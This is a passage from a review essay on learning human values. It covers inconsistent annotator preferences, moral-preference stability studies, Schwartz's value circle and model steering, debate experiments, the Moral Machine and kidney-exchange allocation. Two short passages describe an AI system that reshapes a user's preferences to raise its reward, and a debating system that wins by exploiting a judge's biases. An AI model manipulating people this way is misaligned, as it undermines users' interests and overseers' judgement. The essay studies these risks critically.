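| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Very different scores for the same trivial content | Exclude it or give it less weight |
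| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot | Scores that change with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstands the task or isn't reading carefully | High scores for obvious failures | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | Similar scores across times and wordings | Train on it |

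To find out why someone's answers vary, a developer can repeat a question later, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask several questions about the same value. Answers that change over time suggest non-attitudes, those that change with the wording suggest constructed preferences, and those that change with the order of the options suggest careless answering. Someone who contradicts themselves across related questions may have no position or an unsettled one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend using interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to check whether people interpret a question differently.

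Ghafouri and colleagues tried some of these tests on two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored language models' replies on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues counted two ratings as inconsistent if the same person scored similar content at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. In about half of the 136 PRISM cases, however, the two replies weren't identical, so the different scores may have been justified.

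Only 44 of the PRISM cases involved exactly the same prompt, reply and model. The researchers sorted these by hand into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could reasonably see that answer as balanced or evasive.

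The researchers relied heavily on content to sort the cases, looking for non-attitudes where they couldn't think of any preference a score might express. All 25 non-attitudes concerned small talk or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases were about values, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and none as a non-attitude. PRISM therefore provides some evidence that people score greetings arbitrarily, but almost none that they lack preferences about moral or political matters.

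Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three to be equivalent. On those three pairs, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and another 0.

A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. One of the reactor prompts mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other emphasised getting the most power. Their average ratings were 80 and 65. For two prompts about finding security flaws in software, 22% of people gave very different ratings, but the averages were 48 and 49. Individual inconsistencies nearly cancelled out for the software prompts but not for the reactor prompts, so a developer can't assume that a large sample will remove them.

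The paper reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points, but the details in its appendix support smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

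To study the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and checked whether most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, although a developer would remove only one half. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would change if they removed a random half. Some would, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

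The measure of inconsistency has a more serious problem. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy, it compares how much the person's ratings vary within the theme with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a question about protecting passwords at 10 and one about stealing them at 90 will seem less consistent than someone who rates both at 90, even if neither person would ever change a rating.

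This might also explain why the "inconsistent" annotators gave lower harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases verdicts towards leniency, but these annotators may have been paying more attention to what each prompt asked for. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model. There is some reason to doubt that it would, since *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) found that models of individual people's choices were more accurate than a model built around stable preferences.

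### Weak preferences or none?

An economist might reply that a learner should expect inconsistent answers. In a *random utility* model, how much a person values an option varies from one occasion to the next around a stable average. The logistic rule is one such model. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and the inconsistency lets the learner measure how strong that preference is, as in the fruit-and-cake example.

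Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many constructed preferences, but object that it doesn't separate weak preferences from non-attitudes, or from answers that change because of wording or order. In the disease experiment, for example, people's answers change with the wording. A developer could add this effect to the model, but would still have to make a normative assumption about which wording, if either, brings out what people value.

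Asking people the same question twice helps detect non-attitudes. In the earlier example, A won 70% of the comparisons. If everyone mildly preferred A, choosing it 70% of the time, 42% of people would change their answer the second time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If 40% firmly preferred A and the rest answered at random, only 30% would change (half of the 60% who answered at random). But someone who changes their answer half the time might either value the options equally or have no way of ranking them. A small improvement to one option, like the extra $500 for the pottery job, could help a researcher tell which.

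In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same moral questions up to twenty times. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, based on facts such as how long each had waited and how many years of life each would gain. They judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and facts in a different order. The larger of the two studies included 52 people who had answered at least half of the questions.

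When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, individuals gave the same answer at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time on average. If asked twice, someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time would contradict themselves about a quarter of the time. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer.

Haste doesn't seem to cause this instability, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Their answers were least stable when the weights inferred from their choices gave the two patients nearly equal claims. The logistic rule predicts this pattern for weak preferences, and the pattern is hard to explain if people have no moral views at all. It is still a problem for a value-learning system, because close calls are the most informative about how someone trades one consideration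 off against another. Boerstler and colleagues add that someone who is indifferent between two patients may answer differently each time without being inconsistent, though the result still matters to the patients.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Part of the disagreement between models of the same person came from having so little data, since models trained on a simulated person who always followed a fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time.

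Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study and analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The models also tended to get worse over time for the least stable people.

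Some participants gradually relied more on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought. A developer would want to ignore the later answers if participants were getting tired, and the earlier ones if they were still working out their views. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which is happening and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

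### Preferences that the system changes

The researchers in these studies tried not to influence anyone's moral views. A deployed AI system may interact with someone every day for years, and its actions can change what that person wants.

Suppose a listener gets 6 points of enjoyment an hour from jazz and 4 from pop. If her music service plays only pop for a month, her enjoyment of pop will rise to 8 and her enjoyment of jazz will fall to 3. A system that maximises her enjoyment at each moment can score higher by changing her taste. A system that maximises enjoyment according to her original taste would never play her pop. Neither reward function measures whether the change would be good for her. People are often glad that someone introduced them to new music, but they also regret habits that an app encouraged.

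In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should stop treating preferences as fixed. They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a person's sense of identity to abstract values. These layers can conflict, and all of them can change. Some of the change comes from choosing, because people often value an option more after they pick it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. Even a long questionnaire might therefore alter the preferences it is supposed to measure.

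Kanwal and Tran therefore treat alignment as a control problem in which a system's actions affect both the world and the person's preferences. The designer's task is to govern how those preferences develop. For example, the preferences should remain coherent and well informed, people should endorse them on reflection, and they should not result from manipulation.

This is a useful account of what current methods omit, but its standards for acceptable influence are normative assumptions that may be hard to apply. A system that can change what people want may also be able to change what they endorse on reflection. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) had already compared eight ways of defining alignment when a system can influence preferences. Each either permitted influence that seems undesirable or made the system too cautious.

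### Testing the questions on people first

If people's answers depend on how they are asked, developers need to know which ways of asking work best. Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that only experiments on people could settle this. People might give worse answers to a direct question than when asked to compare two options in light of a particular argument. Irving and Askell wanted the answers people would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and no biases, though they weren't sure that such answers are well defined for real people.

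Irving and Askell's main example was *debate*, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The method works only if honest arguments tend to win. Debate could help a good judge reach correct answers they would never have found alone, but a system might win by exploiting a judge's biases. In 2019 AI systems couldn't yet debate well in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play all three roles. Psychologists could then study the human part of the method without waiting for better AI systems.

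They had tried this informally. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge couldn't see the photograph, but each debater could reveal one pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. But in a debate about theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding.

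Irving and Askell listed seven questions for social scientists, including whether good judges can be identified, whether training improves people's judgement, and which kinds of questions people answer most reliably. They also announced that OpenAI, where they worked, was starting this research and hiring social scientists.

Researchers have made the most progress on debate. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they consulted a single expert who might be lying. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. These experiments needed questions with known answers, as Irving and Askell had said they would. They don't show how well people judge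 debates about values, where there are no known answers to check against.

Research on asking people directly about their values is at an earlier stage. It includes the kidney studies and the experiments in which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reworded questions to fit a learner's model of choice. Repeating a few questions would be an easy next step. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would cost about $250. They had to use PRISM and PluriHarms because annotators in the more widely used RLHF datasets seldom rate the same output twice, so nobody can check how stable their preferences were.

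## Can psychologists' lists of values say what a machine should learn?

A person's judgements of particular options can change with the wording of the question or from day to day, but the broad goals behind those judgements may change less. Psychologists measure these goals with *value inventories*, questionnaires in which people rate how important each value on a list of basic values is to them. If the list is accurate, a designer could give it to a learning system as a starting point, so that the system wouldn't have to infer every value from behaviour.

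### Ten values in a circle

The best-known inventory comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He derived ten values from people's biological needs, the demands of social interaction and the survival needs of groups. Conformity, for example, is on the list because people can't interact smoothly unless they restrain impulses that might hurt others.

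| Value | What the person wants | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
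| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | To respect the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The values form a circle in roughly this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values express similar motives, so someone who pursues achievement will often gain power too. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Pursuing success can get in the way of helping others, and seeking novelty can undermine old customs. People rank the values very differently, but Schwartz argues that the same conflicts organise everyone's priorities.

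This leads to the testable prediction that an opinion's correlations with values should fall steadily around the circle, from the value with the highest correlation to the one with the lowest. In a survey of more than 35,000 Europeans, those who agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish tended to put more weight on universalism and hedonism, while those who disagreed tended to put more on conformity and tradition, as Schwartz expected.

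Schwartz's first questionnaire asks people to rate a list of named values. A later one describes imaginary people and asks respondents to compare themselves with each. Its longest version has 57 questions and measures 19 narrower values, introduced in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012). Some people rate everything as important, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their scores. This step alone gives the scores for the ten broader values an average correlation of about −0.11 with one another. Some values will therefore appear to conflict whatever people answer, so the evidence for the theory is in which values conflict.

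### Does the circle hold everywhere?

Schwartz reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations. To check whether the list was complete, local researchers in 18 countries added values they thought were missing. They assigned each addition to an existing value beforehand. Each one correlated with that value as expected, and no eleventh value emerged. Schwartz accepts that no test can prove the list complete.

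The evidence for the circle is more mixed. Much of it comes from multidimensional scaling, a technique that draws a map in which closely related values lie near each other. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, point out that researchers have judged these maps subjectively and that the technique is biased towards producing circles. They collected 318 tables of correlations between the ten values, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. The tables differed so much that they sorted them into eight clusters before fitting a mathematical model of a circle. Only three clusters fit the model well and adequately matched the structure Schwartz had proposed.

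Schwartz (2022) still holds that people everywhere experience the main conflicts, such as openness to change versus conservation. That could be true even where the full circular model doesn't fit, since a cluster can depart from the model just because two neighbouring values have swapped places.

For *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch gave the newer questionnaire to 53,472 people. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. Comparing countries' averages is harder. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that several studies of a 21-question version could separate only seven values, and even those lacked the full measurement invariance needed to compare averages.

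### What a learner could take from the theory

A person's scores on the ten values can't settle every choice, so they are not a utility function. Two people could give security and stimulation the same ratings, yet one might move abroad for an extra $5,000 a year and the other might refuse $50,000. The ratings roughly indicate how much weight someone gives each value, but they don't include groundings, the functions that score how well an option serves a value, such as how much using a litre of fuel detracts from universalism.

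The circle also describes differences between people. A negative correlation between achievement and benevolence means people who care more than average about one tend to care less than average about the other. The correlation doesn't show how much of one any individual would give up for more of the other.

A learner could still use Schwartz's list as a set of candidate values. A designer who has picked the features of a reward function by hand could compare them with the list and notice, for example, that tradition is missing.

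The circle could constrain the learner's starting probabilities. Suppose achievement and benevolence have a correlation of −0.4. If someone's achievement score is two standard deviations above average, the learner should predict a benevolence score 0.8 standard deviations below average. But the uncertainty around that prediction is still 92% of what it would be without the achievement score, so a little direct evidence about the person should outweigh the prediction.

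A machine needs a common scale if it is to average over different values. The questionnaire's ratings put ten values on one scale of importance for a single person, but one person's "very important" may not equal another's, and the trouble with comparing countries suggests that it often doesn't.

### Training models on survey ratings

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, used Schwartz's list to change how language models judge everyday disputes. They wrote 594 statements that each express one of the ten values. One achievement statement, for example, is about aiming high and working hard to get there. The researchers had three open models rate, from 1 to 6, how much each statement motivated them. They then trained a separate copy of each model for each value. The training data gave that value's statements the lowest rating, 1, and kept the model's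 own ratings for the other nine values.

On statements the models hadn't seen in training, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. But a model may rate a value highly in a survey without acting on it, so Nie and colleagues also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses a friend a large loan. A judge who cares a lot about security should side with the writer, while one who cares less should be more likely to side with the friend. Another model, GPT-4o, had labelled each post with a value and the verdict to expect from someone who cares less about it. Two people checked 290 of the labels and found most reasonable.

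The score was

gain = Δp(expected verdict) − Δp(opposite verdict) + ½ × Δp(remaining verdict)

where Δp is the change in the probability that the model gives to a verdict, compared with a copy trained on unaltered ratings. The table shows the gain in percentage points. The other three values came up in too few posts.

| Value reduced | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
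| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Average, weighted by number of posts | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

Judgements therefore moved in the expected direction on average, but by less than it appears from the figures. Moving 10 points of probability from one verdict to its opposite counts as a gain of 20, so Qwen's average could reflect a shift of as little as 9 points. Security alone also accounts for more than half of that average, which would be about 9.5 without it, slightly below Llama's.

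Conformity failed in all three models, although they had learned to rate it lower. Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording was the cause. About 75% of the conformity statements contained words of restraint such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", and only 20% contained words of action such as "choose" or "support". When GPT-4o rewrote the statements in more active language, the gain became positive in every model, between 2.0 and 3.6. Rewriting self-direction, benevolence and universalism in the language of restraint reduced their gains in all three models, and universalism in Qwen fell from 14.6 to −11.8. The effect of training on a value therefore depended heavily on its wording, even though the rewrites were meant to preserve the meaning.

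Raising a value's ratings to 6 had much weaker effects than lowering them, probably because most ratings were already high. In text-based games that reward players for reaching goals, lowering the ratings for achievement reduced all three models' scores. Lowering the ratings for power had mixed effects and raised Qwen's score.

Nie and colleagues used no human ratings in training. They treated the values on Schwartz's list as settings that can be adjusted in a model, and found that adjusting some of them works. This does not show whether a model would serve people better if its settings matched their answers about their values.

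### Do a model's values move together?

Nie and colleagues trained each model to keep its other nine ratings unchanged, so their results provide little evidence about the circle. Chen and Shen (2026) studied the side effects directly in *Value Alignment Tax*. They generated 29,568 test items, each pairing a social situation with an action that expresses or suppresses a value, and had four models judge the actions before and after steering. They used example answers to steer the models to favour security more, or to favour power, stimulation or hedonism less. They also trained one of the models.

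For each pair of values, they calculated the correlation R between the shifts in the two values across situations. They combined these into one index:

index = √(Σ R²) / √10

The sum runs over the ten-by-ten table of correlations. For steering by examples, the index ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. Including each value's perfect correlation with itself would make the index at least 1, so Chen and Shen presumably left those correlations out. If so, an index of 0.12 means a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two different values.

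Chen and Shen conclude that the trade-offs closely mirror the organisation of human values. They point out that the values most entangled with others, often conformity, tradition and security, are neighbours on the circle. But Schwartz's theory implies that neighbouring values should rise together and opposing values should move apart, and the index can't distinguish these patterns because it squares the correlations. The correlations are also small, so the resemblance is at most suggestive.

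Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, did examine the direction of the effects. They prompted ten models to hold or reject values at chosen strengths, using Schwartz's theory and three other lists, including moral foundations theory. When a prompt asked for two similar values, the effects roughly added up. When the values were opposed, models tended to favour one at the other's expense, as Schwartz's circle suggests. Other results fit the circle less well. A strong request for universalism reduced conformity even when the prompt also asked for slightly more conformity, although the two values are only about a quarter of the circle apart. Conformity was also among the hardest values to change when it was the only one prompted.

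These effects were hard to measure. When several models rated how strongly a text expressed a value, in 48% of cases they disagreed about whether it supported or opposed the value. Kim and colleagues had models rank texts instead, which cut disagreement to 29%. They warn that the resulting scores are comparable only within a single value, so the method doesn't show how much of one value is worth giving up for another.

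### Steering by a group's values

Kim and colleagues also used value profiles to predict the opinions of 22 American demographic groups. They built each group's profile from 5% of the poll data and put it in the prompt. Average accuracy in predicting a group's most common answer rose from 56.6% to 59.1% for one model, from 51.2% to 55.7% for a second and from 56.8% to 59.1% for a third.

The comparison prompts gave only the group's name, so the profiles had the advantage of containing information from the polls. A fairer test of the value theories would give the comparison prompts the same 5% of answers without converting those answers into values. If these prompts did as well as the profiles, the lists of values would have added nothing to the data.

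The World Values Survey could supply profiles for a far more varied population. Its repeated waves record the beliefs and priorities of people around the world, and the seventh, conducted from 2017 to 2022, has about 95,000 usable respondents. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converted these answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and sorted the respondents into five types. The largest type, with 37% of respondents, scored high on stimulation and self-direction, while another 24% scored fairly low on all ten values. If a learner started from one average profile, that profile would describe few of these people well.

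Copying the profile of an existing language model would be worse. Zhang and colleagues applied the same conversion to 106 models and found that most differed more from their closest country than any two countries differed from each other. The size of this gap depends on how the researchers translated survey answers into Schwartz's values. They also report that about half of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the people of any country. This is less surprising, because a model that answers repeatedly is more like one person than a nation.

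### Does the human structure carry over to models?

A designer can use the circle to predict side effects only if models' values are organised like people's. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models rank the same 140 statements, chosen to cover the whole circle. The people's rankings fell into three viewpoints, which the researchers named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. Some families of models matched this structure much better than others, and even models with good overall scores could differ from it in particular regions.

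The human structure comes from differences between people, but each model's structure comes from differences between its own repeated rankings. A poor match between the two might therefore reflect random variation in the model's answers rather than its priorities.

The largest experiment on how training in one value affects others used a different list. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) extracted 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. They trained four open models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, by two methods, and tested every trained model on 11,188 scenarios in which two of the 66 values would lead to different actions.

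If a model acts on a value in a share a of the relevant scenarios before training and a′ after it, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

Suppose a model respects privacy in 60% of conflicts, and training on honesty raises this to 80%. This closes half of the gap to 100%, so G is 0.5. If the share instead fell to 30%, G would be −0.5.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects before training. Similarity between the values' descriptions barely predicted which values would rise together, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing examples of behaviour that supports or opposes each value worked considerably better. The best method compared the model's internal activations during such behaviour and reached a correlation of 0.45. The highest correlation any similarity measure could have reached was about 0.89, because it gives each pair of values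 a single score, while training on one value can affect a second more than training on the second affects the first.

The researchers also trained models on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a message that went against those values into the conversation. Models were better at returning to their values when the six values had similar activations (a correlation of 0.43). Having similar descriptions made no significant difference.

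The figure of 0.05 is only indirect evidence about Schwartz's theory. The study did not measure distances around his circle. The circle is based on which goals people find compatible, and two opposed values can have very similar descriptions, such as "control over other people" and "concern for other people". The 66 values are standards for an assistant, such as being honest and considerate towards third parties, and they come from a company's document rather than a theory of human motives. A correlation between different people's priorities also differs from the effect of training one model.

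In a comparison closer to Schwartz's theory, Liu and colleagues checked how well three ways of grouping values matched the effects of training. They scored each grouping by how many standard deviations better it did than random groupings. A grouping based on activations scored 2.6, an existing list of 16 categories that draws on Schwartz's theory scored 1.6, and a grouping based on descriptions scored 0.95. Theories of human values may therefore contain some useful information about models, though less than the models' own activations do. A direct test would train models on each of Schwartz's ten values, without constraining the other nine, and check whether the effects on those nine weaken with distance around the circle.

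### What the lists leave out

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found signs that some lessons people draw from stories don't fit Schwartz's list. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and translated every summary into the same 14 languages. Three people read each version and each wrote down its moral, producing 588 morals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another 392. The same two models then labelled every moral with any of Schwartz's ten values it expressed.

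GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the human-written morals and 2.6% of the model-written ones. Gemini found none in 4.8% and 0.1%, respectively. Both models found more morals outside the list among the human-written ones, but their figures differ too much for either to be a good estimate of how much the list misses. Wu and Piper did not have people check the models' labels.

The researchers had also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like a model's work. This may have removed some conventional lessons that people really wrote. But it can't explain most of the gap, because even if every discarded moral had expressed one of the ten values, GPT-4o's figure would have fallen only to about 32%.

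A larger problem is that a moral doesn't have to express a value. One participant wrote "Fate takes strange paths", which is a belief about how the world works. Such a moral can fall outside Schwartz's list without showing that the list lacks a value. The study does give a reason to be careful about letting models write a learner's examples of human values. The models' morals overrepresented common values such as security and benevolence, and underrepresented less common ones such as power and hedonism. Readers still preferred the model-written morals, so asking people which examples they like wouldn't reveal the imbalance.

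Some considerations that guide people's choices aren't goals. Someone may keep a promise because they made it, even when breaking it would better serve everything they rate as important. A learner that had only Schwartz's ten values would have to treat a promise as one more thing to trade off. Kim and colleagues added separate lists of duties and rights to Schwartz's values.

The ratings also reflect people's circumstances. Schwartz reports that people usually come to care more about values they can easily pursue and less about those they can't. People whose jobs give them freedom of choice, for example, put more weight on self-direction and less on conformity. Power and security, however, matter more to people who lack them. A machine that took these ratings as its goals might offer little independence to someone who had stopped hoping for it. To do better, its designer would have to decide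 which priorities people hold only because of their situation, and the questionnaire doesn't separate those from the rest.

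## What happened when people's moral judgements were built into systems?

A value questionnaire shows roughly what someone cares about, but not whom they would save in a car crash or which patient they would give a kidney to. Designers can ask people for these judgements directly and train a system on the answers. Researchers have tried this for self-driving cars, kidney transplants and everyday conduct, and have collected values for chatbots in a similar way.

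### Forty million decisions about car crashes

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected nearly 40 million decisions through a website that attracted more than two million people from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Visitors answered "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking one of the two outcomes, usually for 13 dilemmas in a row.

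The dilemmas varied nine factors: the victims' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to save them. Because each dilemma varied several factors at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately:

effect = P(spared | has the attribute) − P(spared | has the opposite attribute)

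Visitors spared the young in about three-quarters of the dilemmas that set young against old (an effect of 0.49). The other two strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer. Visitors also tended to save women, fit people and people of high status.

Preferences differed between countries. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a cluster that included Latin America and France. But among the 492,921 visitors who described themselves in a survey, none of the nine preferences reversed when responses were split by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion.

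Awad and colleagues didn't propose that cars should simply follow these preferences. Their participants were self-selected, and a German government commission had already ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between victims by personal features such as age. The researchers argued that policymakers who agreed with the commission should know that much of the public might object.

### From survey to voting system

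Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, had used part of the same data to build a system that makes the decision. Their data came from 1.3 million voters, who had made about 14 comparisons each. For every voter, the system learned a list of weights w for 23 features, such as the number of girls or male executives in a group. The model assumes that

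P(A over B) = Φ(w · (A − B))

where A and B are the feature lists of the two outcomes. The dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the results. The function Φ turns the total into a probability, much as the logistic rule does. The system then averages the weights of all the voters and picks the outcome with the highest total.

This is fast enough for a car that has to decide in a split second. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, if the averaged model is right, the outcome it picks would also win under most familiar voting rules, so the designer doesn't have to choose between those rules.

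The system picked the same outcome as a simulated election in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% of tests with ten. The voters in that election were the learned models, not the people, so the test measured how much was lost by averaging the models. It doesn't show that the models matched the people or that the decisions were right.

Averaging voters' modelled preferences can reverse the majority's choice. Suppose two voters pick A over B 80% of the time, and a third picks B 99.9% of the time. On average, A gets 53% of their votes. But the model scores the first two voters' preference for A at 0.84 each and the third's preference for B at 3.09, so the average favours B. The third voter has more influence because they choose more consistently, whether or not they care more. The 98.2% figure suggests that such reversals were rare in practice.

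Fourteen comparisons are also very few for learning 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 voters and only ten features, the learned models produced the correct winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expected many individual errors to cancel out across a large population, and the results improved when they simulated 40 voters. In a related project on distributing donated food, where many participants answered up to 100 questions, the learned models predicted people's choices with about 90% accuracy.

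The Moral Machine's question had no option for treating people equally, and adding more voters can't correct an error that the question causes in everyone's answers.

### What people chose when equality was an option

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether forcing people to choose whom to save affected their answers. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. One group had to choose whom to save, and their answers closely matched those from the Moral Machine. Another group could also choose to treat both sides equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of those who had to choose saved the women, while 97.9% of those with the extra option chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the second group's most common answer for every factor except the number of lives.

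In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues objected that the first two of Bigman and Gray's options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They argued that an equally accurate wording of the third would have been to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions but remained very high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%).

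Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, 585,531 visitors had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, and could choose the midpoint to express a preference for equality. The midpoint was the most common choice for gender, fitness and social status. Status was the only factor on which the slider answers clearly differed from the choices in the dilemmas, where visitors had favoured high-status people. Awad and colleagues concluded that the dilemmas may have revealed a bias that people wouldn't want a car to act on.

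Under both methods, therefore, most people wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, but the results differed on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and the elderly treated equally, whereas visitors who set the sliders clearly favoured the young. Neither result is decisive. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, and people often adjust too little from a starting point, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did when they bid for bets.

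Awad and colleagues also pointed out that visitors who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves when choosing whom to save. If millions had done so, the measured effect would have disappeared. This is a reasonable defence of the survey, but a weak one for a voting system trained on it. Suppose 90 out of 100 voters ignore gender and 10 always save women. The average weight on gender is then slightly above zero, so the car saves the women whenever two groups differ only in gender, even though 90 of the voters tried to keep gender out of the decision.

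Deleting gender from the list of features would itself be an ethical choice, and one that doesn't come from people's answers. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes this point about race, which the Moral Machine never included. Bigman and Gray suspect that dilemmas about race would have revealed racial bias, and that few people would want cars to reproduce it. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects more generally to using the survey as a benchmark for ethical decisions, because doing so treats survey data as a stand-in for moral facts.

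### Who should get the kidney?

Some patients who need a kidney know a willing donor who is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange arranges swaps between these patient-donor pairs, using an algorithm to find the swaps that allow the most transplants. Sometimes several solutions allow equally many. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried using the public's judgements to break these ties.

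The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The most common suggestions were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then each judged all 28 possible pairs of eight imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem.

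To turn these answers into scores, Freedman and colleagues used the rule

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

where pᵢ is the score of patient i. This is the logistic rule in another form, with pᵢ = e^(β × r(i)). The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.24, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

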